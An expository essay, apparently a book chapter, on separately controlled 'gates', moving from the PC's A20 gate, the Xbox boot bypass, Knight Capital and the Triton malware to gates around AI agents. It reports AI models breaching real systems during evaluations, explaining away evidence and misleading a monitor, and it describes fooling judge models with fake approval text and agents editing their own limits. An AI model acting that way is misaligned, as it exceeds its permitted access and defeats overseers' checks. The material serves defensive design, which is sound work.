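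Microsoft's *MS-DOS* support article on EMM386 states that VCPI was on by default and that a switch called NOVCPI turned it off. Jemm is a free memory manager whose developers publish its documentation in FDOS's *emm386*. According to that documentation, however, Microsoft's version of NOVCPI only withheld memory and left the VCPI calls working. Jemm's own version refuses the call that an extender needs to get started, but a user can turn VCPI back on from the command line or unload Jemm entirely.

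This shows how an ordinary request for convenience can remove separate control, though it was not a security failure by the standards of DOS. A firm would lose that control in the same way if it ran its invoice assistant under a restricted account and later gave that account administrator rights because a new tool needed them to install.

### The pin that skipped the Xbox's secret code

In 2001, Microsoft released the Xbox, a games console made largely from PC parts, so it had an A20 gate. Microsoft wanted the console to run only approved software. The main system software was in flash memory, which an owner could replace or rewrite, so Microsoft put 512 bytes of secret start-up code in a different chip. This code appeared at the top of the address range, in place of the flash memory there. The processor fetches its first instruction from 0xFFFFFFF0, sixteen bytes below the top, so the secret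 code ran first and was supposed to check the next piece of software before starting it.

Steil (2005), in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, tells how the Xbox Linux Project got around it. They connected the processor's A20 pin to ground, which is the signal for blocking. The processor then started from a different address:

0xFFFFFFF0 AND NOT 0x00100000 = 0xFFEFFFF0

The new address was one megabyte lower. The secret code covered only the top 512 bytes, but the contents of the flash memory repeated throughout the top 16 megabytes. The console therefore started by running whatever instructions the owner had put in flash, without checking them.

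By then, a student, Andrew Huang, had already read the secret code from the wires between two chips, and Microsoft had thrown away thousands of chips and changed the code. The project extracted the new version within days of getting a revised console, using a small program in flash to copy it out. Someone presumably released the A20 pin first, since the secret code's addresses have bit 20 set.

Steil blames Microsoft for not studying the processor's leftover functions. He was one of the attackers and openly mocks Microsoft in the paper, so his guesses about what the engineers knew deserve some caution. The attack itself follows from the address arithmetic and the memory layout.

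The Xbox had a second weak switch, the one that turned the secret code off. At startup, the secret code ran set-up steps stored in flash, and those steps could write to the chip's control registers. One of these registers could hide the secret code, so Microsoft added a filter that looked for writes to that register's address, 0x80000880, and altered the value. But the hardware ignores seven bits in such an address, so a write to 0xC0000880 reached the same register and got past the filter.

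In the revised console, Microsoft left the faulty comparison in place but changed the hardware so that the machine crashed if it tried to run from the top 512 bytes with the secret code turned off. This stopped the attack and another that the hackers had kept to themselves, in which they wrote the address one byte at a time. Because turning the switch was now useless to an attacker, the filter no longer had to recognize every way of reaching it.

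The Xbox kept the A20 override even though it did not run the DOS programs for which IBM had invented the gate. This gave control to anyone who could reach the pin and ground it, a concern that also comes up in the dispute over kill switches in AI chips. An AI gate could have a similar weakness if developers add a setting that skips approvals during testing and forget to remove it. If the setting is stored in a file, the invoice assistant may well be able to edit it.

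### Limits under the broker's exclusive control

US financial regulation requires separate control in stock trading, for example. Stock exchanges accept orders only from their members, which are mostly brokers. Before 2010, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name, bypassing the broker's systems. The broker was responsible for those orders but could not stop them.

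The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ended this in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the exchange, and to reject any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication. The rule puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer can write any trading program it likes, but neither the customer nor the program can raise the limit.

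The rule has one exception. A broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, under a written contract. The broker that provides the access keeps control of the financial limits.

Knight Capital, a large US broker, showed on August 1, 2012 that owning the controls is not enough. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The system still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order had been filled, and in 2005 Knight had moved the counter without retesting the function. In July 2012, Knight's staff installed new code that reused the signal that had once started the old function. They updated seven servers but missed the eighth, where the signal would still start the old function.

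When the market opened, the eighth server responded to the signal by running the old function, which kept sending orders without counting them. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold, and it lost more than $460 million. Staff made matters worse during the incident by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly.

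In October 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The SEC's order found that Knight had no adequate check on orders as they left the system, such as comparing them with the orders that had come in. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. Its monitoring tool depended on people watching a screen. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

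Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. Knight had the right limit, $2 million, and exclusive control over it, but the limit was not part of a gate. If it had blocked orders automatically, it would probably have acted within the first few seconds.

The Knight case is better evidence for checking orders as they leave the system. The faulty server was the component that should have stopped itself, so only a check outside it could have caught the error reliably. The case is little evidence about a controller that looks for a way around its limits, because Knight's software was neither learned nor hostile.

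### A key left in the programming position

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such plants have ordinary control computers that run the process and separate safety controllers that shut it down if, say, the pressure gets too high. The safety controller is a non-learned gate with a simple job. The attackers' malware, Triton, targeted a Triconex safety controller made by Schneider Electric.

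The controller had a physical key switch. With the key set to "run", the controller was meant to reject changes to its program. An engineer who wanted to load new logic had to walk up to it and turn the key to "program". This is a strong form of separate control, because no message sent over a network can turn a key. But someone had left the key in the "program" position. The attackers had already reached a computer that engineers used to program the safety system, and from there they could load code into the controller.

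The plant escaped serious harm partly by luck. In August 2017, the attackers' code made some controllers fail an internal check, and those controllers shut the process down safely. Investigators looking into the shutdown found the malware, which the security company FireEye described publicly that December.

Turning the key back would not have been enough, because once the malicious code was in the controller's memory, it could accept further commands whatever the key's position. The controller's software must have been enforcing that position, and the attackers had changed the software. A key that physically disconnected the memory's write circuit would still have blocked writes, but only if someone had turned it.

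People leave such keys in the wrong position to avoid walking across the plant each time they need to make a change. After the attack, Schneider Electric advised customers to leave the key in "program" only while they were programming, and to show an alarm on operators' screens whenever it was in that position. An AI gate needs the same precaution for maintenance. If an engineer switches off the payment limit to test a new supplier's account, the limit should switch back on automatically after an hour.

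### Testing who controls an AI gate

These cases suggest several ways to check whether an AI gate is separately controlled. A model's record of good behavior can't replace these checks. In experiments, AI models have interfered with off switches that their software could reach.

The firm with the invoice assistant should first make sure that only the gate holds the bank password. The firm can test this by logging in to the assistant's account and trying to make a one-dollar payment that bypasses the gate. The attempt should fail because the account lacks the password, not because the assistant's instructions forbid such payments. The account should also lack the password that changes the gate's settings, which the firm can test the same way.

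Next, the firm needs to find out where the gate's rules and the data they depend on are stored, and whether the assistant can change either. The $2,000 daily limit might be in a protected file on another computer, but if the gate adds up the day's spending from a ledger that the assistant maintains, deleting an entry would let the assistant spend more than the limit. The clock the gate uses to determine when a new day begins needs the same protection as the list of approved payees.

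The assistant might also be able to edit the source code for the gate's next version. Suppose the firm uses the same AI model to maintain its software. The model has no access to the running gate, but it can change the source code, which an automatic process installs every night. It could therefore raise the gate's limit by the next morning. The firm should require a person to approve changes to those forty lines, using an account that the model cannot use. This adds little work because the gate seldom needs to change.

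The last test is who can release a block. The firm can safely let the assistant block its own payments, for example if it suspects that an invoice is fraudulent, but only someone else should be able to lift that block. The password lock at port 92h works the same way, since software can set it but not clear it. If restarting the gate clears the block, the firm also has to keep the assistant from restarting it.

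The approval has to reach the gate by a route that the assistant cannot imitate. If the assistant can send email from the manager's account, a button on a separate page that requires the manager's own login is better than an email. For large payments, the gate could require two people to agree, an AND condition that the later A20 controls lacked.

For the robot arm, the equivalent of the bank password is the power to restore torque. The computer that runs the neural network should have no connection to the circuit that restores it, and the reset button should be where a person can see the whole work area before pressing it. If technicians have a key that overrides the light beam during repairs, the arm should not be able to run at full speed until they remove the key.

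## Checking that the gate is in the position it reports

A gate's controls show the requested position, which may differ from the actual one. The BIOS can report the A20 gate's position and whether an attempt to switch it succeeded, but Linux doesn't rely on either report. When a PC starts, Linux tests the gate by writing a number to memory and checking where it ended up.

### How Linux tests the A20 gate

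Linux needs the gate to pass, because a blocking gate hides every odd-numbered megabyte. The test is in a file called a20.c, whose listed author is the programmer H. Peter Anvin. It uses two addresses that differ only in bit 20:

0000:0200 → 00000 + 0200 = 0x000200

FFFF:0210 → FFFF0 + 0210 = 0x100200

If the gate is blocking, the second address turns into the first, and both lead to the same place in memory. The test works like this:

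1. Save the number stored at 0000:0200.
2. Add one to the number and write it back to 0000:0200.
3. Pause briefly, then read the number at FFFF:0210.
4. If the two numbers differ, the gate is passing. If they match, return to step 2, up to a fixed number of times.
5. Restore the original number.

The number has to keep changing because a match can be a coincidence. Suppose the gate is passing, the lower location holds 500 and the upper one happens to hold 501. The first round writes 501 and reads 501, as if the gate were blocking. The second round writes 502 and still reads 501, which shows that the gate is passing. Anvin, in *x86/boot*, a January 2026 discussion of changes to the file, points out that the upper location's contents can't be known beforehand, so any single test value might already be there. If the gate is already passing, the test ends on the first or second read.

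A mismatch proves that the gate is not blocking only if the read reaches memory. If the machine has a cache between the processor and the gate, an old cached copy of 0x100200 could produce a mismatch while the gate is blocking.

The short version of the test makes up to 32 reads. The long version makes up to 2,097,152 (2^21), because the keyboard controller runs its own program and can take a while to act on a command. Anvin writes that the developers found machines that needed that many. If each pause lasts a microsecond, the long test can wait about two seconds.

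Linux starts with the short test, since newer machines already have the gate passing. If that fails, it tries the methods of setting A20 one at a time and tests after each:

- It calls the BIOS and runs the short test. It then waits for the keyboard controller to be ready and runs the short test again, in case the BIOS call worked late.
- If the keyboard controller responds, it sends the commands for passing and runs the long test.
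- It sets bit 1 of port 92h and runs the long test.

Linux goes through this sequence up to 255 times. If every test fails, it prints "A20 gate not responding, unable to boot" and stops.

The current code ignores the BIOS's reply. A patch to the Linux kernel (2000) checked the reply but ran the test anyway, with the comment "BIOS reported success, verify that it really did work". The last step of that patch repeated the test forever, so a computer with a broken gate would hang without explanation. A later patch by Anvin (2001) introduced the limit of 255 attempts and an error message.

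Linux treated some machines differently. An older a20.c in the kernel has a special case for Voyager, a family of multiprocessor computers, with the comment "On Voyager, a20_test() is unsafe?" On those machines, Linux sent the keyboard controller its commands, skipped the test and returned success. The question mark suggests that the programmers weren't sure the test was unsafe. On AMD's Elan chips, using the keyboard controller caused a crash, so Linux set port 92h and repeated the long test without a limit.

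A system with a protective gate should stop with an error if the gate won't respond. Of the other two approaches, skipping the test hides the fault, and waiting forever doesn't tell the operator what is wrong.

A test at startup also can't detect later changes. According to the patch from 2000, some BIOSes failed to restore port 92h when a computer woke from suspension, so the gate could have changed position after Linux verified it.

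### How long a fault stays hidden

The light beam in front of the robot arm may go months without anyone crossing it. If its relay fails in that time, nobody notices until a technician runs a proof test or a person walks through the beam. Safety engineers have a simple formula for this risk, based on λ, the rate of dangerous undetected faults, and T, the time between proof tests. Lundteigen and Rausand derive it in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, their teaching slides at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

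Just after a successful test, the chance that the gate is broken is zero. After t hours it is about λt, and just before the next test it is about λT. The average over the whole interval is half of that:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

Suppose λ is 10⁻⁶ an hour, or one fault in a million hours. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and the result is 0.0044. If someone crosses the beam at a random moment, the arm fails to stop about one time in 228. Monthly tests make T 730 hours and reduce the probability to 0.00037, or one in 2,740.

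The same figure is the fraction of time for which the gate is not working. With yearly tests it is 0.0044, or about 38 hours a year. That averages many years without a fault and a few in which the gate is broken for months. When a yearly test finds a fault, the gate has been broken for six months on average, and someone has to review everything that passed through it in that time.

The gate will pass almost every test, so testing is easy to neglect. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a device with twice this fault rate would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one.

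### Two gates that fail together

The obvious improvement is a second gate in series, so that either one can stop the arm. If the two fail independently and a technician tests both on the same day, the formula becomes:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ (λT)² / 3

The divisor is 3, not 4, because each gate's chance of being broken peaks at the same time, just before a test. With yearly tests, the result is 0.000026, or about one in 39,000.

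Real devices share a supplier, a room and a maintenance crew. Engineers therefore assume that some fraction of faults, written β, disables both gates at once. These are *common-cause faults*, and a second gate gives no protection against them:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

If β is 10%, the first term is 0.00002 and the second is 0.00044. The total is about 0.00046, and the shared cause accounts for about 95% of it.

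| Arrangement, with λ = 10⁻⁶ an hour | Average probability of failure | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| One gate, yearly tests | 0.0044 | 228 |
| One gate, monthly tests | 0.00037 | 2,740 |
| Two gates, yearly tests, no shared faults | 0.000026 | 39,000 |
| Two gates, yearly tests, 10% shared faults | 0.00046 | 2,200 |
| Two gates, yearly tests, 20% shared faults | 0.00089 | 1,100 |

On these numbers, testing one gate every month is slightly better than buying a second one and testing both once a year.

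The 10% may be optimistic. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They suggest values of β from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where the industry's data handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The figures varied widely between installations, and some had no shared failures for certain types of equipment, so a plant's own records are a better guide than the average.

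Two copies of the forty-line payments program would do much worse than fire dampers because they would share every bug. If both read the spending limit from the same file, one typing error would raise it in both. A useful second gate would be a different kind of device with its own settings, such as a limit the bank enforces on the account.

### Faults the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the proof test finds every fault. Proof tests are not fully effective, so *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) accounts for faults that only a real demand reveals. These faults can remain until a thorough overhaul or the end of the equipment's life.

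Their effect is large. Suppose that yearly tests find 90% of dangerous faults and that the other 10% stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years:

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600 / 2 = 0.0039 + 0.0044 = 0.0083

The few faults that the test misses add more risk than all the ones it finds, and testing every month would reduce only the risk from the ones it finds. A technician who breaks the robot arm's beam and looks at the warning lamp has tested the sensor, but not the contacts that cut the motor's torque. The lamp still lights up if those contacts have welded together, so the technician has to watch the arm.

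The formula also covers only random hardware faults, such as those caused by wear. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) explains that the international standard IEC 61508 handles systematic failures separately, through requirements on how people design and maintain the system. A mistake in the payments program has no hourly failure rate, because it is there from the first day and produces the same wrong answer whenever the same input comes up. Putting 10⁻⁶ into the formula for such a program would therefore give a precise but meaningless number.

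The formula also assumes that the equipment has to act no more than once a year. If the invoice assistant proposes a forbidden payment every week, a gate that breaks in February will let one through within a week, long before the annual test.

The average assumes that demands arrive at times unrelated to the fault, so it doesn't apply when there is an opponent. A thief who keeps trying the door will find the 38 hours when the lock doesn't work, and a learned controller that keeps looking for ways around a refusal might find them too.

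### A network block that nobody had tested

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that a gate around some of its models had been passing when everyone believed it was blocking. Before releasing its Claude models, the company tests how well they can hack by having them find information hidden on another machine in a simulated network. Irregular, an outside company, had built some of the test environments. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup, and these environments were connected to the internet.

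According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew this until late July. Anthropic began checking on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three cases, covering six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the same cause, also based on Anthropic's account.

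The first search missed a set of runs that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which a Claude model then reviewed. The review found the same four serious cases and no others. The result is reassuring, but it depends on a learned model's judgment, and the first search had also relied on AI agents.

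In the fourth case, a second control also failed. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Anthropic's account that the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort it, but the abort command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, and the run ended only when it reached its text limit. Presumably nobody had tested the abort command in that setup either.

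In July, Anthropic called the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it had concluded that the models' reasoning had also failed. They had explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic also said it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

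The evidence for the new diagnosis is fairly good. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had treated the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. When Anthropic showed the same system outputs to fresh copies of the model without the earlier context, they were much more likely to treat the systems as real. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

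Another model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and decided that it was connected to a replica of the entire internet. The system behind a gate therefore shouldn't be relied on to check the gate's position, even when it is capable and seems to be checking in earnest.

The model's explanations also misled one of the monitors into treating the Mythos 5 case as if nothing real was at stake. Anthropic ran this existing monitor, itself a Claude model, over the record of the case, and it flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the monitored model's reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

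Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It paused the exercises and made several changes before resuming them:

- By default, the environment has no internet access, and someone must verify this before every evaluation.
- A trained classifier watches for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
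- Before the real runs, the model itself tries to get out of the environment, under close supervision and without an internet connection.
- Prompts give boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and no longer as claims ("You do not have internet access").

The last change is easy to make and sensible, because an instruction still applies if the gate turns out to be passing, while a false claim gives the model a reason to treat everything it reaches as part of the exercise.

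While making these changes, Anthropic found other misconfigured environments that its models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. The mistake with Irregular was therefore probably not a one-off. It was also a systematic fault, which no value of λ would have predicted. The company believes that the four cases would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That seems right, because the models used a connection that was already there. Trying to load a public web page from each machine in the environment would very likely have revealed the connection in January.

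### A connection that must fail

The practical rule is to test the gate's effect at its output before and during each run. For a network gate, that means attempting a forbidden connection and confirming that it fails.

Anthropic includes such a check in a ready-made container (an isolated software environment) for its coding agent Claude Code. The container's firewall allows connections only to a list of approved sites, with a few exceptions. When the container starts, a script tries to load example.com, which is not on the list, and stops with an error if the page arrives within five seconds. The script then tries to reach GitHub, which is on the list, and stops with an error if it can't.

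The second attempt is necessary because the first one counts any failure as success. If the network were down, or the program that fetches web pages were missing, example.com would be unreachable and the firewall would appear to work. Linux's check was easier because a single mismatch was enough to show that the gate was passing. Testing a protective gate requires showing that it blocked something, and there are many other reasons why something might not get through.

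The check covers only the route it tries. The same firewall also allows the agent to make SSH connections, which programs use to log in to other computers, but the script doesn't test them. It would print that verification had passed even though the agent could still send data out over SSH.

The firm with the invoice assistant could build a somewhat stronger check by renting a small test server, outside its own network, that the assistant has no legitimate reason to contact. Before each session, a launcher program that the assistant can't edit runs on the assistant's computer, under the assistant's account, so the same restrictions apply to it. The launcher tries to reach the test server by its numerical address, once for each kind of connection the computer can make, and then tries to reach the payments gate, which should answer. Meanwhile, another computer outside the firewall confirms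 that the test server is running.

| Test server | Payments gate | What it means | Start the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be reached | Answers | The network gate blocked every route tried | Yes |
| Can be reached | Answers or not | The network gate is passing | No |
| Cannot be reached | Does not answer | The network or the launcher may be broken | No |

If the assistant can log in to other machines, the launcher has to repeat the test from each one, because any of them may have a connection that the assistant's own computer lacks.

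The launcher repeats the test every minute while the assistant works. The runs in Anthropic's four cases lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a single test at the start could have left a later fault unnoticed for more than a day. With a test every minute, a failed gate goes undetected for 30 seconds on average. An agent can send a lot of data in that time, so repeating the test limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

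The best place to look for the result is the test server's log, on the far side of the gate. If a connection from the assistant's computer appears there, the gate let it through, whatever the launcher recorded. The server can then signal a separate device to disconnect the computer's cable from the office network.

A test also has to be harmless even if the gate is broken. To check the $2,000 limit, the firm can submit a $2,001 payment to another account it owns. If the gate wrongly approves the payment, the money stays with the firm.

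For the robot arm, a technician can break the beam at the start of each shift and time how long the arm takes to stop. The beam's distance of 0.8 meters is based on a stopping time of half a second. If worn brakes increase that to 0.7 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 1.12 meters before the arm stops. The arm could then hit someone even though the sensor, the relay and the warning lamp all worked correctly.

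## What a fixed rule can and cannot decide

A gate can pass every test and still give wrong results if its rule leaves out necessary information. The A20 gate's rule uses one bit of the address. When the processor sends out the address 0x100000, a Pascal program that relies on wraparound needs byte 0, but a program that keeps data above one megabyte needs the byte at 0x100000. The address is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the address treats the two programs alike, and one of them gets the wrong byte.

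Nothing on the address lines identified the two programs, so extra circuitry there could not have distinguished between them, and the choice had to come from software.

A gate on an AI agent can lack a fact in the same way. No gate can enforce certain other rules, even with a complete record of the past.

### What a gate can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program and stops it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. Five years later, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed that a monitor can enforce more if it can also hold actions back and insert them later. Ray (2026) builds on both results in *What Can Be Enforced?* and asks what a gate can enforce when an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email or moving money, are irreversible.

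In this setting, the agent proposes one action at a time. The gate has a record of which earlier actions took effect, and it must allow, block or replace each new action before it happens. A rule divides all possible sequences of actions into permitted and forbidden ones. A *bad prefix* is an opening stretch of actions that makes the sequence forbidden whatever comes next. For example, if the daily limit is $2,000 and the agent has already spent $2,300, no later action can undo the violation. A rule is a safety property if every forbidden sequence has a bad prefix.

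A good gate meets two requirements:

- It is *sound* if the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes.
- It is *transparent* if an agent whose proposals all comply gets every one of them through unchanged.

Either one is easy to achieve alone. A gate that blocks everything is sound, and a gate that passes everything is transparent. Ray proves that a gate can be both exactly when the rule is a safety property and a program can always work out whether the actions so far form a bad prefix. (The theorem leaves out rules that permit nothing at all.)

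One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate keeps a record of the actions that have taken effect. When the agent proposes another, the gate blocks it if adding it to the record would produce a bad prefix, and allows it otherwise. The gate is sound because every sequence that violates a safety property contains a bad prefix, and the gate never lets one form. It is transparent because a permitted sequence contains no bad prefix, so the gate blocks nothing in it.

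The other half shows that no gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule that is not a safety property. Suppose one were. Some forbidden sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … has no bad prefix, so for every step t, some permitted sequence begins with the same t actions. If the actions of the forbidden sequence are proposed one at a time, the gate has the same information up to step t as it would for that permitted sequence. Transparency requires it to allow the permitted sequence, so it allows xₜ in both cases. This holds at every step, so the gate lets the whole forbidden sequence through, which contradicts soundness.

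Ray's formal definition of soundness needs a small correction here. It counts a sequence as safe if it has no bad prefix, so it counts x₁, x₂, x₃, … as safe. The argument works if soundness instead requires the completed sequence to obey the rule, as Ray presumably intended.

Ray shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties, even if it is free to replace actions or choose at random.

### Four rules for an assistant

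Ray's main example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money, much like the one that pays a small firm's invoices. Four rules for Ray's assistant show the different cases.

*Transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a daily cap.* The gate keeps a counter for each combination of recipient and day, and applies one test:

allow a transfer if (amount already sent + new amount) ≤ cap

A new day starts a new counter at zero. The firm's own limit covers all payees together and needs only one counter a day.

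*After the user withdraws permission, the assistant must send nothing more.* To enforce this rule, the gate needs a single bit of memory, which it sets when the user withdraws permission and never clears. The gate can enforce both this rule and the cap exactly.

The rule *the assistant must never email personal data to someone who is not on the approved list* is also a safety property, because a violation happens with one particular email. The gate can look up the recipient, but enforcing the rule also requires knowing whether the text contains personal data. A search for phone numbers and dates of birth would miss "the woman in flat 12 who had surgery in March". If the gate received a correct yes or no for each email, it could enforce the rule exactly. Without that, like the A20 gate, it has a workable rule but lacks a fact it needs to apply it. In practice, a learned judge has to supply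 the answer.

No gate of this kind can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", even with perfect information about the past. A confirmation could always arrive later, so there is no bad prefix. A transparent gate has to allow any payment the assistant will later confirm. But the gate has to decide before it can be determined whether the confirmation will follow, and it can't recover the money afterwards.

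The kind of monitor that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described could enforce the last rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrived, but only where a delayed payment is as good as a prompt one. A firm can often get most of what it wants by rewriting the rule as a safety property. It could use "No payment without a prior confirmation" if confirmation can come first. Otherwise, "No new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" would limit it to one unconfirmed payment at a time. A 24-hour deadline for confirmation is less useful because it sets a definite time at which the rule is broken, but a gate can't stop that time from arriving.

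### Rules that nobody can check in advance

A firm that writes a rule would like to know before installing it whether it can ever block anything, since a typing error could make it useless. Ray proves that no program can determine this for every rule if rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so a method that worked for every rule could also determine whether any given program eventually stops. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no method can do that for all programs.

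The question becomes answerable if counters only go up and the rule compares them only with fixed numbers. Once a total has passed the cap, its exact value no longer matters, so the checker can treat all totals above the cap as one case. The same rule applies to every recipient, so checking one covers them all. Caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions fit within these restrictions, so a firm loses little by keeping its gate's rules this simple, and it can then have a program look for rules that never apply.

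### The errors of a learned judge

The rule about personal data needs a judge, such as a language model that gives each email a risk score from 0 to 100. The gate blocks any email that scores at or above a threshold. It can mistakenly let a violation through (a *miss*) or block a harmless email (a *false block*). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

Ray measured both with judges of several sizes on 60 labeled actions, setting the threshold for various target miss rates. The table gives average results for two judges, one with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 7 billion.

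| Target miss rate | Smaller judge: misses | Smaller judge: false blocks | Larger judge: misses | Larger judge: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 58% | 6.4% | 3% |
| 20% | 11.8% | 15% | 10.0% | 3% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 9% | 11.0% | 3% |

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 emails to people who are not on the approved list, and 10 of them contain personal data. With the 10% target, either judge would catch about nine of the ten. The larger judge would also block about 30 harmless emails, and the smaller one about 570. Even with the larger judge, about three in four blocked emails would be harmless, because few of the emails contain personal data.

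The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that for any fixed set of information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate. No voting scheme or wrapper can get below that rate without new information. A judge that also has the earlier correspondence might do better.

### What calibration promises

In the 5% row, both judges blocked everything because of how Ray set the threshold. In this method, called conformal calibration, the judge scores n known violations. The threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is (n + 1) times the target miss rate, rounded down.

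With 15 known violations and a 10% target, the threshold is the lowest of the 15 scores, because 16 × 0.1 = 1.6, which rounds down to 1. If a new violation is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 16. It therefore scores below all the others and gets through one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time, which is close to the measured 6.4% and 6.9%.

With a 5% target, 16 × 0.05 = 0.8, which rounds down to zero, so no score qualifies and the method blocks everything. A 5% target needs at least 19 known violations. If the target covers a run of 20 actions, the simplest version of the method divides it by 20, and the resulting target of 0.25% per action needs at least 399 known violations. Few firms have that many examples of their own assistant leaking data.

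Calibration guarantees an average miss rate over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and only if future violations are like the ones in the sample. It does not limit false blocks. Ray also tried 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them attacks, from AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents. To meet the 5% target, every judge had to block every instruction. At the 10% target, a judge based on Google's Gemma 2 model missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. The judges were given only the instruction, not the action or its context, so the figures probably understate what a well-informed judge can do.

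An attacker has no reason to send violations like the ones in the sample. Ray kept the violations the same but added a short text to the judges' input, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. In a smaller test, a judge calibrated to miss at most 10% of violations went from missing 3.7% to 88.9% under the most effective wording.

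Ray gives a limit on the damage:

chance that a run contains a missed violation ≤ δ + H × η

Here δ is the calibrated target for the whole run, H is the number of actions, and η is the most that an attacker can add to the miss rate by changing what the judge reads. With δ = 5%, 20 actions and η = 1%, the limit is 25%. With η = 20%, the sum is far above 100%, so the formula guarantees nothing. The firm could set a stricter target to bring the limit back to 5%, but it would need proof that η is below 0.25%. Testing attacks can't prove this, because a better attack may always exist. Calibration is therefore a poor defense against an attacker, though it manages a judge's ordinary mistakes well.

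Over 949 full runs of an agent based on a small model, the smaller judge cut successful attacks from 4.7% of runs to 0.4%. But it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The larger judge blocked 12% of calls and barely affected task success, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of runs, and that drop could be due to chance. Tests on fixed lists of actions can't predict these results, because blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next.

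### Keeping the model out of the decision

Several agent designs keep learned models out of the final decision because persuasive text can sway such models. These designs are mostly a response to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes the strictest design, a "command gate". The language model can only choose an action from a finite list and supply its details. A fixed program checks the request against the rules and the context, such as who the user is and how confidential the data are. If the request passes, another fixed program makes the call. Under one example rule, if the agent has just read something from an untrusted source, the gate denies any action that reads confidential files until the user confirms.

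Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that nothing the model writes can make this gate allow an action that is not on the list or that the rules deny. The theorem holds if the check always gives the same answer for the same input, involves no language model and has complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through it. The conclusion follows almost directly from these conditions, so the theorem is most useful as a list of what to verify in a real installation. The paper sets goals of blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and losing less than 10% of task success, but it measures neither.

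The command gate leaves open who writes the rules. A person can write a spending cap in a minute, but a general assistant handles thousands of different tasks, and a rule that suits one task can obstruct another.

### Rules written by people and by models

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For a household robot, a rule might stop the robot (the response) when it is about to pour a liquid (the event) and the target is not on a list of things that may get wet (the condition). Fixed code evaluates the event and the condition. The response can be to stop, ask the user or take a set action, but it can also be to have the language model reconsider, in which case the outcome depends on a learned model again.

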